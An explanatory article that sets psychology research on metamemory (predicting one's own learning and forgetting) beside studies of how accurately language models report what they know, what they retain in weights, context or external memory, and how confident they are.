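# Can AI models accurately report what they have learned and what they will retain?

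## What does a learner report when it says what it knows or will remember?

Metamemory is a learner's knowledge of its own memory and its monitoring of that memory as it learns. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, mostly by asking them to predict how they will do on a memory test and then giving them the test. Researchers now ask similar questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it.

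We can ask either a person or an AI model whether it will still know something later. In *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) showed twenty University of Haifa students sixty pairs of words, each for four seconds. After each pair disappeared, the students estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would recall the second word in a week when shown the first. Their estimates averaged 54%, but a week later they recalled 18% of the words. Another twenty students, who took the test right after studying, predicted 52% and recalled 53%.

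Suppose a user tells Anthropic's assistant Claude about a nut allergy and asks whether it will still know about the allergy next month. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory across chats is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise accounts. It leaves out topics such as health unless the user changes a setting, and the user can edit or delete any saved item. To answer correctly, Claude would need to know the user's account type, memory settings and list of saved items, whereas the student has to judge how fast a memory will fade. The comparison with the student is much closer for the things a model has learned that are stored in its trained parameters.

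### Four judgments

Psychologists distinguish several judgments that learners make about what they know and what they will remember. These judgments differ in the information available to the learner.

A **feeling of knowing** is a judgment that one knows an answer, made without recalling it. A quiz contestant relies on one when pressing the buzzer before the answer comes to mind. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, report that people can judge fairly accurately whether they could answer a general-knowledge question, and can do so faster than they can recall the answer. The judgment can be based on how familiar the question seems or on part of the answer, such as its first letter.

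A **judgment of learning** is a prediction, made during or after study, of the chance of recalling an item on a later test. The learner can base it on how easily the item comes to mind, how closely the two words of a pair are related, or whether an attempt to recall the item succeeds now. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork, 2008) discusses experiments in which people studied pairs such as ocean–tree and then judged their chance of recalling the second word. The judgments were far more accurate when they came after a delay and people saw only "ocean". Most participants in a similar experiment reported that they had silently tried to recall the missing word. That is a sensible strategy, but it complicates the measurement because a successful attempt strengthens the memory, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. Answering a question does not ordinarily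 change a language model's parameters, so this complication mostly does not apply to models.

Nelson and Narens warn that people may judge whether they will remember an item while it is still in short-term memory. Those judgments predict recall well for the next minute but badly for an exam next week. A model that answers a question about a fact stated a few lines earlier in the conversation is in much the same position.

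A **prediction of learning** is a judgment of how much further study or training will change performance. Kornell and Bjork (2009) introduced the term in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory* to distinguish it from a judgment of learning, which concerns study that has already happened. A learner can start from the present state of its memory, but to predict what three more rounds of study will add, it also needs a belief about what studying does. In a 1985 experiment by Coyne, which Kornell and Bjork describe, people predicted their recall for six lists from the study time allowed, before seeing any of the words, so they had only such a belief to rely on.

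A **prediction of forgetting** is a judgment of how much a learner will lose by a later time or after later training. It also requires a theory, of how memories fade or how new material disturbs old. Koriat and colleagues call the Haifa students' answers judgments of learning, while Kornell and Bjork count them as predictions of forgetting, since a good answer has to allow for the week in between. Kornell and Bjork argue that the students would surely have noticed the loss if they had made the same judgments at the end of that week. People believe that study helps and that memories fade, but they often fail to apply these beliefs when judging a particular item, a tendency that Kornell and Bjork call the stability bias.

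| Judgment | Put to a student | Put to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing | Do you know the name, even if it won't come to you? | Could you answer this question? (before it answers) |
| Judgment of learning | You have studied this pair. Will you recall it on the test? | You have had training on this fact. Will you get it right on the test? |
| Prediction of learning | How much better will you do after three more rounds? | How will your score change after another thousand examples? |
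| Prediction of forgetting | How much of this will be gone in a week? | Which of these facts will you get wrong after training on something else? |

A model could answer the last two questions fairly well using only general knowledge of how neural networks train. People can do the same by applying a textbook forgetting curve to themselves. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a prediction came from general knowledge or from information about the learner's own case.

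### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens describe memory as working on two levels. The object level contains the ordinary processes of learning and recalling. The meta-level contains a model of the object level, much as a map is a model of a town. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction.

Nelson and Narens use the running example of a student preparing for an exam. She first decides how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she expects to forget before the test. She then studies each item until she judges that she knows it that well. Her monitoring (judging what she knows) therefore guides her control (deciding whether to keep studying), and a bad judgment leads to a bad decision. In one experiment they describe, people who were told to study each item until they were sure of getting it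 right later recalled 49% of the items.

Developers usually control a language model's training. They choose the examples and decide when to stop, and the model at most reports on the result. Nelson and Narens allow for a mechanism like this, which has information about a system but no power over it. It is also unclear how much a model monitors itself without being asked. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that language models may not separately evaluate their own internal states unless a prompt calls for it.

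Nelson and Narens regard people as imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes. They treat introspection the way someone who studies telescopes treats a telescope, pointing it at a known object and recording where the image is right and where it is distorted, rather than taking the image as a true view of the sky, as early astronomers did. This approach suits models at least as well as people, because it requires only a report and a test to compare it with. A researcher doesn't have to take a view on whether a model has experiences.

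### Calibration, resolution and gamma

Predictions can be accurate in two ways. **Calibration** is how closely their level matches the level of performance. For example, someone who gives many items a 70% chance of being recalled should recall about 70% of them. A simple summary is the bias, which is the average prediction minus the percentage recalled, so a positive number means overconfidence. **Resolution** is how well the predictions separate the items that will be recalled from those that won't. Koriat and colleagues note that calibration bears on the decision whether to keep studying, and resolution on which parts of the material to study.

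The usual index of resolution in memory research is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation. To compute it, take every pair of items in which the learner recalled one and not the other. If the recalled item had the higher prediction, the pair is concordant. If it had the lower one, the pair is discordant. Then

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions that carry no information about order. Suppose a student judges five items and takes a test today, and suppose that a week later only the first item survives.

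| Item | Judgment | Recalled today | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 80% | yes | no |
| 3 | 60% | no | no |
| 4 | 40% | yes | no |
| 5 | 20% | no | no |

The judgments average 58%. Today the student recalls three of the five items, or 60%, so the bias is −2 points. Pairing each recalled item with each unrecalled one gives six pairs. Five are concordant and one is discordant, because the student recalled item 4 but not item 3, which had a higher judgment. Gamma is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. After a week, the student recalls only one item, or 20%, so the judgments are now too high by 38 points, a bias of +38. But that item had the highest judgment, so all four pairs are concordant and gamma is 1.

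In the Haifa experiment, the students who took the test at once had a bias of about zero and an average gamma of .67, while those who waited a week had a bias of almost 36 points and a gamma of .70. Reporting only one of the two measures would badly mislead readers.

Gamma leaves out pairs with equal judgments and pairs in which the learner recalled both items or neither, so it can rest on very few comparisons (the perfect score above rests on four). It is undefined if the learner recalls everything or nothing. Even a learner with perfect self-knowledge can score below 1. Spellman and colleagues imagine someone who has learned sixty words, ten at each of six chances of recall from 0 to 100%, and who judges every chance correctly. That person will still recall some of the 20% words and forget some of the 80% words. Spellman and colleagues put the resulting gamma at .84, and a direct count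 of 760 concordant and 60 discordant pairs gives .85.

Researchers measure the same two properties in language models with different statistics. Steyvers and Peters call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity". A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. When no two confidence scores are equal, gamma is twice the AUC minus one, so an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a gamma of 0.5. For calibration, computer scientists often report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy. In this measure, unlike in the bias, overconfidence on some answers does not cancel underconfidence on others.

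### Where a language model holds what it has learned

A language model can hold a fact in its weights, in its context or in an external store, and "forgetting" means something different in each.

The **weights** are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns input text into output. Training means adjusting them. Developers first pretrain a model on a broad collection of text, which gives it most of its language and general knowledge. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it follow instructions, take on a style or learn particular facts. Fine-tuning usually changes the pretrained weights, but sometimes it leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on set of weights called an adapter.

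The **context** is the text currently available to the model: the conversation so far, any documents in it, and the model's own earlier output. The model's weights don't change as it uses this text. The context has a maximum length, and software may remove text before the context reaches it. For example, Anthropic offers a feature that removes old tool results as a long task nears the limit. Recall can also suffer well before the limit. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes "context rot", in which a model recalls material from its context less accurately as the context fills up.

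An **external memory** is a store outside the network, such as a folder of notes or a database, from which software copies entries into the context when they seem relevant. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, so the model has some control over what it keeps. Forgetting can mean that someone deleted or overwrote an entry, or that the search failed to find an entry that is still there.

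Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, compared the three directly, using eight users' long chat histories from a benchmark. They gave the facts in these histories to the same model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, in different ways: as text in the context, as a searchable store that returned the five closest entries, or through an adapter that they trained further after every session. They asked questions right after the relevant session and repeated them up to 80 sessions later. With the raw dialogue in context, the model at first answered 51.3% correctly, but its performance collapsed within 40 sessions as the relevant passages dropped out of the window. A condensed version of the history lasted until about session 60. The searchable store started lower, at 47.8%, and was still at 40.1% after 80 sessions. The adapter started highest, at 59.9%, and fell steadily to 32.4%.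 Its curve looks most like human forgetting, but the decline came from new training and not from the passage of time, which does not by itself change a model's weights.

The severe form of this loss is **catastrophic forgetting**, in which training a network on new material badly damages what it learned earlier. Researchers have known about it since the late 1980s. Despite the name, the old knowledge often survives. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on biographies of invented people until it could recall all the facts, then fine-tuned it only on new people. In one setup, recall of part of the old material collapsed, then partly recovered as the same fine-tuning continued, and only later declined permanently. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the recovery had to come from information still in the weights.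 Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction and biased the model toward the new answers. When they subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned a model on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The model soon almost stopped using the dropped rules in its output, but it could still interpret them in its input. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

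A model's failure to produce something is thus weak evidence that the information has left its weights. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a word they would recognise at once, and psychologists' concept of a feeling of knowing was meant for such cases. The question "will you forget this?" therefore needs a stated test, since a model might correctly predict that it will stop giving an answer even though the information behind it remains in the weights.

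### Why a statement about the weights is not a readout of them

A model can refer to the text in its context when it reports what is there. It can do the same with entries from an external store once the software has fetched them. It can't consult its weights this way, because they carry out the computation that turns input into output but are not part of the input. The weights have no catalogue of the facts they encode, and the model has no built-in operation for listing them. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates external stores best for tracing where an item came from and for logging its deletion, and rates memory inside the network worst for auditing and deletion.

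A model's output "I know this" could have several causes. The question may trigger internal activity that differs between facts the model has learned and facts it hasn't, and the output may reflect that difference. The model may be repeating general claims about language models from its training text. Or fine-tuning may have taught it to use such sentences in certain situations. Only the first cause would give the model anything like privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and records would lack. Distinguishing that cause from the others requires special tests.

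None of this rules out accurate self-report. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, favour the view that people too infer the strength of their memories from cues rather than reading it directly, and by and large people do this moderately well. Models may also have useful cues. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. So models have at least some relevant information that their stated confidence doesn't fully reflect.

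Fang and colleagues' work on adapters shows that a model's report about its memory can be a poor guide to what it remembers. Some of their questions asked for details the user had never given, so the correct response was to decline. A system with a text store can search it and find no such entry. The adapter-based model had nothing to search, and when it went wrong it invented specific salaries and body weights. How often it declined depended on its training examples. When the researchers removed the ones that taught it to decline, its accuracy on these questions fell from 88% to 1%. With those examples included, the model kept declining even as it lost the facts it had learned. Over 100 sessions, its accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 81.7% to 88.1%, while its accuracy on every kind of factual question collapsed.

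Fang and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to a fixed refusal sentence after each question. This probability separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones very well, with an AUC of 0.918, but it predicted whether the model's actual answer was wrong at about chance level, with an AUC of 0.516.

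## When are people right about their own learning, and when are they wrong?

Psychologists have two accounts of how people make judgments of learning. In the simpler one, called direct access, studying a pair of words leaves a memory trace, and the learner senses the trace's strength and turns it into a percentage. Recall also depends on that strength, so judgments and test results should agree fairly well. Any disagreement would come from other influences on recall, including changes to the trace between the judgment and the test.

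*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) defends the other account, cue utilization. On this view, learners infer how likely they are to remember something from cues that usually go along with good memory, because they have no way to sense the strength of the memory trace. A buyer similarly guesses the state of a used car's engine from its mileage and sound.

Koriat sorts the cues into three groups. Intrinsic cues come from the material. For example, the pair cow–milk looks easier than citizen–fox. Extrinsic cues come from the conditions of study, such as how often and for how long the learner saw the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own processing, such as how quickly the second word came to mind or whether the learner got the pair right on the last test.

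Learners can use cues in two ways. In a theory-based judgment, they apply a belief about memory, such as "related words are easier" or "I'm bad with names". In an experience-based judgment, they go by a feeling of ease or familiarity. That feeling is often a good guide because well-practised material usually comes to mind more readily, but it can be wrong. The accuracy of either kind of judgment depends on how well its cue predicts success on the particular test.

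### Difficulty counts for more than practice

If learners sensed the strength of a memory, anything that strengthened it should raise their judgments and their recall by similar amounts. Koriat tested this with students learning lists of 50 Hebrew word pairs. Students saw each pair for five seconds, judged their chance of recalling its second word, and took a test at the end of the list. Sixteen students then went through the same list again. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points, but their judgments rose by only 16. The difficulty of the pairs, however, affected judgments slightly more than recall. Across all 32 students, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and judgments were 35 points higher.

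Students could still have direct access to strength if they sense it correctly but convert it badly into percentages. That would explain why their judgments rose too little with practice, but the same bad conversion should also have shrunk the effect of difficulty. In a later experiment, with study times of two, four or eight seconds, the judgments understated both effects, but proportionally they understated the effect of study time more. Going from two seconds to eight raised recall by 10 points and the judgments by 4. The gap between easy and hard pairs was 51 points in recall and 42 in the judgments.

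Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan tested the two influences against each other in a 1997 experiment that Koriat describes. Participants studied related pairs until they had recalled each one correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one correctly eight times. Weeks later, they remembered the unrelated pairs better because of the extra practice. Right after studying, however, they had expected to remember the related pairs better. People who made their predictions a day after studying correctly expected to remember the unrelated pairs better.

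### Private information comes with practice

Koriat had another 24 students study 70 word pairs and take a test on them, four times over. The gamma between judgments and recall, which measures how well the judgments separate the pairs students recall from the ones they forget, rose from an average of .66 in the first round to .89 in the fourth. The judgments also came to depend less on whether the two words in a pair were related (that gamma fell from .93 to .73).

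Koriat then matched the students at random and used each one's judgments to predict their partner's recall. In the first round, the partner's judgments predicted recall about as well as the student's own, with a gamma of .63. The students were apparently judging which pairs would be easy for anyone, and not yet drawing on anything specific to their own memories. By the fourth round, gamma was .58 for the partner's judgments and .89 for the student's own.

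Koriat takes the widening gap as a sign that students had privileged access to the details of how they had learned and recalled each pair. But the gap also fits a more modest explanation. From the second round on, students' judgments agreed more closely with the test they had just taken (gamma .94) than with the next one (.84), so they probably relied heavily on whether they had got a pair right last time. The stranger had never seen those results, and someone who had might have predicted a student's recall as well as the student did.

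### Waiting before judging

A short delay makes the judgments more accurate without these rounds of practice. *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children* (Hughes, Taylor and Thomas, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber that found an average gamma of .42 for judgments made right after study and .77 for judgments made after a delay. This is one of the most robust findings in the field, but the advantage disappears if people see the whole pair again when they make the judgment.

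Nelson and Dunlosky, who discovered the effect in 1991, attribute it to where the answer is when the learner makes her judgment. If the answer is still in short-term memory or on the screen, she finds out little about whether she could retrieve it from long-term memory. After a delay, when she sees only the first word, she has to try to retrieve the answer, much as she will on the test.

Spellman and Bjork objected in 1992 that trying to recall a pair is also retrieval practice, so a successful attempt helps the prediction come true. Suppose a student has learned twenty pairs equally well and has a 50% chance of recalling each one on any attempt. She tries them all, then gives a high rating to the ten she recalls and a low rating to the other ten. If trying changed nothing, she would recall about five from each group on the final test, and gamma would be 0. But if each success raises the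 later chance of recalling that pair to 90%, she will recall about nine of the ten pairs she rated highly and five of the others. Comparing recalled with unrecalled pairs across the two groups then gives 45 concordant comparisons and 5 discordant ones, for a gamma of .80. This looks like excellent monitoring, even though the pairs were equally memorable until she tried to recall them.

The objection can't fully explain why delayed judgments are more accurate, because trying to recall a word pair also reveals how well it was already learned. In work by Dunlosky and Nelson that Koriat describes, delayed judgments reflected the benefits of spacing out repetitions and of forming mental images that link the two words, and immediate judgments did not. The .77 figure probably overstates how well people can monitor a memory they leave undisturbed, but it is hard to say by how much. This hardly matters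 to a student, because a successful self-test both shows her what she knows and helps her remember it.

Earlier studies found that merely asking people to judge their learning right after study can change what they later remember. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*, a meta-analytical review of this effect, notes that researchers do not yet understand well when it helps memory, when it harms it and when it makes no difference.

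### Judging with the answer in view

To judge whether they will remember an answer they have just read, learners have to imagine seeing the question without it. People are bad at ignoring what they already know. In a 1990 experiment by Newton, participants tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and guessed that listeners would recognise it about half the time, but listeners did so less than 3% of the time.

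Koriat and Bjork describe this experiment in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* and look for the same mistake in people's predictions about themselves. They used pairs of words in which one word brings the other to mind much more often than the reverse. In word-association norms, the probability that "kittens" makes someone think of "cats" is .72, while the probability in the other direction is .02. Twenty students studied 24 such pairs, half in the stronger direction and half in the weaker one, along with 24 unrelated pairs.

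The students predicted they would recall 78% of the pairs in the easy direction, and they recalled 79%. For pairs in the hard direction, they predicted 76% but recalled only 60%. With both words on the screen, the connection looks equally close in either direction. On the test, "cats" appears alone and brings to mind other words that compete with "kittens". Students were also overconfident about the unrelated pairs, predicting 37% and recalling 24%.

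Koriat and Bjork call this error the foresight bias. They stress that it occurs only when the answer brings out a connection that the question alone would not suggest. Seeing the answer is not enough to cause it, since predictions for the easy direction were almost exactly right. In a further experiment, students were also overconfident about pairs such as bed–night and clean–soap, which plainly belong together although people given the first word do not produce the second. Contrary to one of the researchers' expectations, pairs with a weak but real association did not reliably produce inflated judgments in another experiment, though unrelated pairs did.

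The bias is a problem for students because ordinary studying produces it. When a student reads through a list of questions and answers, many of the answers will seem obvious, but she will fail to recall some of them in the exam.

### Ease and type size

Mnemonic cues can mislead too. *The Mismeasure of Memory* (Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz, 1998) looked for a task in which people later forget the answers that come quickly. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered twenty trivia questions. They pressed a key as soon as they had an answer, typed it, and estimated the probability that they could write it down again twenty minutes later on a blank sheet, without seeing the question. They then labelled maps of American states for ten minutes before trying to recall their answers.

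For each of the 79 students in the analysis, the researchers divided the answers into four groups by speed. The fastest took about three seconds on average and the slowest about ten. Students predicted that they would be most likely to recall their fastest answers and least likely to recall their slowest, but they recalled the slow answers more often. Overall, the gamma correlation between prediction and recall was −.035, which is practically zero.

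Benjamin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between knowing a fact and remembering an event. When someone knows a fact well, it comes to mind at once, and they remember little about the moment of answering. A long search makes that moment more memorable, and the blank-sheet test depends on remembering it. If the researchers had repeated the questions instead, speed would probably have been a sensible cue. The students were right that ease of answering matters, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it for this test.

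Benjamin and colleagues think speed itself influenced the students' judgments and wasn't just a by-product of how well they knew each fact. One of their reasons is that if the students had only been judging their knowledge, the better-known facts should also have been easier to recall at the end. They also point to an experiment by Lee, Narens and Nelson, who flashed words too briefly for people to notice them. This raised people's judgments of learning for those words but didn't change their later recall.

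People also expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, but in a 2008 study by Rhodes and Castel, type size made no difference to recall, and doing the task did not teach participants to ignore it. Karlos, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque (2018) analysed 28 experiments on this metamemory illusion in *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?* People may make the mistake because large print feels easier to take in (an experience-based judgement) or because they believe that large print is memorable (a theory-based one).

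### Forgetting that one will forget

Besides the students who expected a test at once or in a week, Koriat and colleagues' Haifa experiment had a third group, who expected it the next day. That group predicted 50% recall and recalled 29%. Across the three groups, recall fell with each delay, while predictions stayed at about half. The prompt after every pair included the words "tomorrow" or "in a week" for the students who had to wait, so they can't simply have forgotten when the test was.

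The problem was clearest for pairs that students gave more than a 50% chance of recalling. Their average judgment for these pairs was 81% whether they expected the test at once, after a day or after a week, but they recalled 76%, 50% and 32% respectively. Asking for a single estimate for the whole list did not help. These estimates were lower, at 37%, 41% and 43%, but they rose slightly with the delay instead of falling.

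Even so, at every delay the students were about equally good at judging which pairs they were more likely to remember (the next-day group had a gamma of .74). Both results make sense if they were judging by how easily they took in each pair. Easy pairs tend to stay easier to recall than hard ones for at least a week, so ease helps predict which pairs they will remember. But the delay before the test doesn't affect how easy a pair is to take in, so predictions based on ease wouldn't account for it.

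People know that memories fade. By the age of four, most children understand that people forget more after a longer wait. Koriat and colleagues described the experiment to 22 other students, showed them the word pairs, and asked how many pairs people had recalled after ten minutes, a day and a week. The students' estimates closely followed the real forgetting curve. This looked like a simple contrast between people who judged from experience and people who judged from theory.

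But when the researchers asked each person the same question about only one delay, the length of the delay no longer affected the predictions. Even students who were told the test would come a year later expected as much recall as students who were told it would come immediately. None of these people had studied the list or were judging their own memory, so a feeling of ease could not have misled them, and they failed to apply what they knew about forgetting over time.

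| What people estimated | At once or after 10 minutes | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual recall in the first experiment | 53% | 18% | – |
| Own recall, one delay per person | 52% | 54% | – |
| Own recall, different delays for different pairs | 67% | 49% | – |
| Other people's recall, one delay per person | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| The same, after hearing about all three delays | 38% | 39% | 22% |
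| Other people's forgetting, one delay per person (converted to recall) | 47% | 33% | 19% |

People predict their own forgetting better when they compare several delays, or when they are asked what they will "forget" instead of what they will "remember". Koriat and colleagues suggest that people store what they know about forgetting as a belief about change, and that they recall this belief when a question mentions a range of dates or forgetting itself, but not when it asks about remembering on one future date.

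They considered two other explanations. The comparison might merely draw attention to the delay, but asking people to imagine taking the test in a week had no such effect, and neither did a cash prize for accurate estimates. Or people may have no idea how much anyone recalls, so when they see several delays they guess for the shortest and lower that guess for the longer ones. This can't fully explain the result, because in the "forgetting" version each person saw only one delay.

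These changes only partly correct the overestimate. People who judged pairs with different delays still expected to recall 49% after a week, and people asked about forgetting gave answers that implied 33%, when actual recall was 18%. Koriat and colleagues didn't test recall in these later experiments, but compared the estimates with recall in the first one. The figures are therefore better evidence of whether people allow for time than of how accurate any one person was.

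### Underestimating what study will do

If people tend to treat their memory as fixed, they should also expect too little from further study. Kornell and Bjork told four groups of ten students that they would study 24 word pairs and take a test on them once, twice, three times or four times, depending on the group. While first studying the list, the students predicted their recall of each pair on their last test. To make sure they understood, the researchers had them complete a sentence saying which test that was. Recall was 36 points higher on the fourth test than on the first. Predictions were only 8 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Other students studied the list repeatedly and took a single test at the end. For them, three extra rounds of study raised recall by 24 points, but predictions fell by 7.

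Kornell and Bjork then tried the methods that had worked for forgetting. They asked each person about several tests, with the relevant one highlighted on the screen, and they reworded the question to ask about the chance of forgetting. Neither helped much. Even a plain warning that memory would improve, "probably more than you think", closed only part of the gap.

| How the researchers asked | Rise in recall, first to fourth test | Rise in predictions |
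|---|---|---|
| One test per person | 36 points | 8 points |
| Different tests for different pairs | 53 | 3 |
| The same, asking about forgetting | 49 | 2 |
| The same, with the warning | 48 | 15 |
| First and fourth test for every pair | 51 | 20 |

The most telling result is in the last row, where people predicted their scores on the first and fourth tests side by side. That format makes it almost obvious that the second number should be higher, yet people still expected less than half of the real gain. They are worse at judging learning than forgetting, because they know roughly how fast memories fade but fail to apply it, whereas they underestimate how much studying helps even when prompted to consider it. Kornell and Bjork acknowledge that this may depend on the material, since people learn word pairs quickly and might have predicted more accurately for textbook passages.

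The same students were too confident about the first test. This combination would be expected if they started with an overly optimistic impression of how well they knew the list and applied it to every later date. Kornell and Bjork compare this to treating memory as a tape recorder, which neither loses a recording with time nor improves it with repetition.

The stability bias also helps explain an older finding that people become underconfident when they study the same list several times and judge their learning each time. They usually start out well calibrated or somewhat overconfident, but underestimate their recall from the second round on, so their average prediction becomes less accurate with experience. Over four rounds in Koriat's experiment, recall rose by 40 percentage points and judgments by 28, even though the judgments became much better at distinguishing the pairs students would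 recall from those they would forget. Half the students heard a tone whenever they got a pair wrong. With the tone, their overall average prediction was close to their recall, at 65% and 67%, but their judgments still rose more slowly than their recall.

People may show this pattern because they predict that the next test will go like the last one and leave out what they have learned since. Kornell and Bjork tested this idea by having students predict their final test score in every round. Students who would take four tests first predicted 30% for the fourth, on which they scored 71%. After a poor first test they lowered their predictions slightly, although they had three more rounds of study to come. Their predictions were 43 points too low in the second round, 30 in the third and 9 in the fourth, so their underconfidence about the final test mostly shrank with practice. Underconfidence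 grows in the usual experiment because people base each new prediction on their last score, and their next score is higher.

### When a judgment deserves trust

People judge their learning most reliably when they have just tried to do what the test will require. Waiting and hiding the answer can prompt such an attempt, but they do little if the test requires something else. Hughes and colleagues had 85 children aged 11 and 12 learn 16 word pairs and spend five minutes drawing snowflakes. The children then saw only the first word of each pair and rated their chance of picking out the second from four options. Although the judgments were delayed and the answers hidden, the average gamma correlation between ratings and test results was only .16 for children who had read the list twice, and .06 for children who had thought up a word to link each pair.

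The kind of test probably explains much of this. A child who can't recall a word may still recognise it, and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so failing to recall a word is a poor guide to the result. Hughes and colleagues chose a recognition test because people usually predict it less well than recall. Children who had taken a practice test and then seen the right answers judged more accurately than those who had only reread the list.

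How useful a learner's impressions are also depends on what she is deciding. Impressions formed during study are usually good enough for choosing which pairs to review, even when the test is a week away, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether to stop studying unless the test follows immediately. For that decision, she would do better to estimate how much she will have forgotten by the time of the test, and to expect to forget more than she estimates.

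People are more accurate when they look back on their learning. Kornell and Bjork had 26 students study a list of pairs and take a test on it four times, showing them the correct answer after each attempt. They then asked half the students how many pairs they had got right on the first test, and the other half how many they had got right on the last. Both groups gave estimates close to their actual scores, even though the students asked about the first test now knew the list far better than they had then.

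Past scores are also a reasonable basis for a forecast, if the learner thinks to use them. In the experiment with repeated predictions, the students who would take four tests improved by 23 points between the first and the second. At that rate, they would have scored 46 points higher on the fourth test than on the second, but they raised their predictions by only 13 points.

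## Can a model tell what it knows from what it does not?

A feeling of knowing comes before the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the closest equivalent for a language model. It asks, "Do you know the answer to the following question?", and allows only yes or no. Researchers can then ask the question itself and compare the two responses. Most experiments, however, ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has already given, so the model can use that answer as evidence.

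### Five ways to measure it

| Measure | What researchers do | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number, such as 80% | Anything that leads the model to write that number, including habits of phrasing from its training |
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model assigns to its answer | How strongly the network favours that answer over the alternatives |
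| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count matching answers | How much the answers vary |
| Activation probe | Train a small classifier to predict correctness from the network's internal activity | Information inside the network, whether or not the output makes use of it |
| Abstention | Let the model decline to answer | The model's chance of being right, and also how readily it declines |

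These measures can disagree about the same answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on 99 trivia questions, using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Confidence stated with the answer separated right from wrong answers very well, with an AUC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. When the researchers showed each model its answer in a separate request and asked for the probability that it was true, the AUCs were 0.959 and 0.920. Scores based on the answer's agreement with three further answers did much worse, with AUCs of 0.790 and 0.765.

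With only three further answers, agreement can take just four values, so many answers tie. More answers might have worked better, but they would not have solved the main problem, which is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. All three further answers agreed with the wrong one in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. People may have this problem too. Steyvers and Peters note Koriat's similar proposal that people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another.

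Stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. DeepSeek got 91% of the questions right and was well calibrated when it gave its confidence with the answer, but its average confidence was only 78% when it judged the same answers afterwards. Rewording the later question moved the two models' scores by 4 to 8 points on average. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which models rating their confidence from 0 to 100 gave one of three values more than 75% of the time. Their ratings were more informative on a scale from 0 to 20.

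Probes can find information about correctness that a model's stated confidence leaves out. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a direction in models' internal activity that carries well-calibrated information about whether an answer is correct. Stated confidence has a separate direction, almost at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04). But researchers train a probe on answers they have already marked, so its success shows only that the information is present. The model may not use that information when reporting its confidence.

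### The first large test

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran the first large study of this kind at Anthropic, on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They started with token probabilities (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model generates in one step). On an open question, a model splits its probability among many wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", so a low probability for each wording doesn't mean the model is unsure of the answer. Lettered options avoid this problem, and with them the largest models were well calibrated. The models did much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because they chose it too rarely.

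For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true" was its confidence score. Without examples in the prompt, these scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding worked examples improved calibration but did less to help the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

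Their second measure, P(IK), for "probability that I know", is closer to a feeling of knowing because it uses the question alone. The researchers had each model answer thousands of trivia questions, 30 times each, and recorded how often it got each one right. They then gave the model an extra numerical output and trained it to predict that success rate. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.864. These predictions came from the trained output, not from asking the model to write down how likely it was to know the answer.

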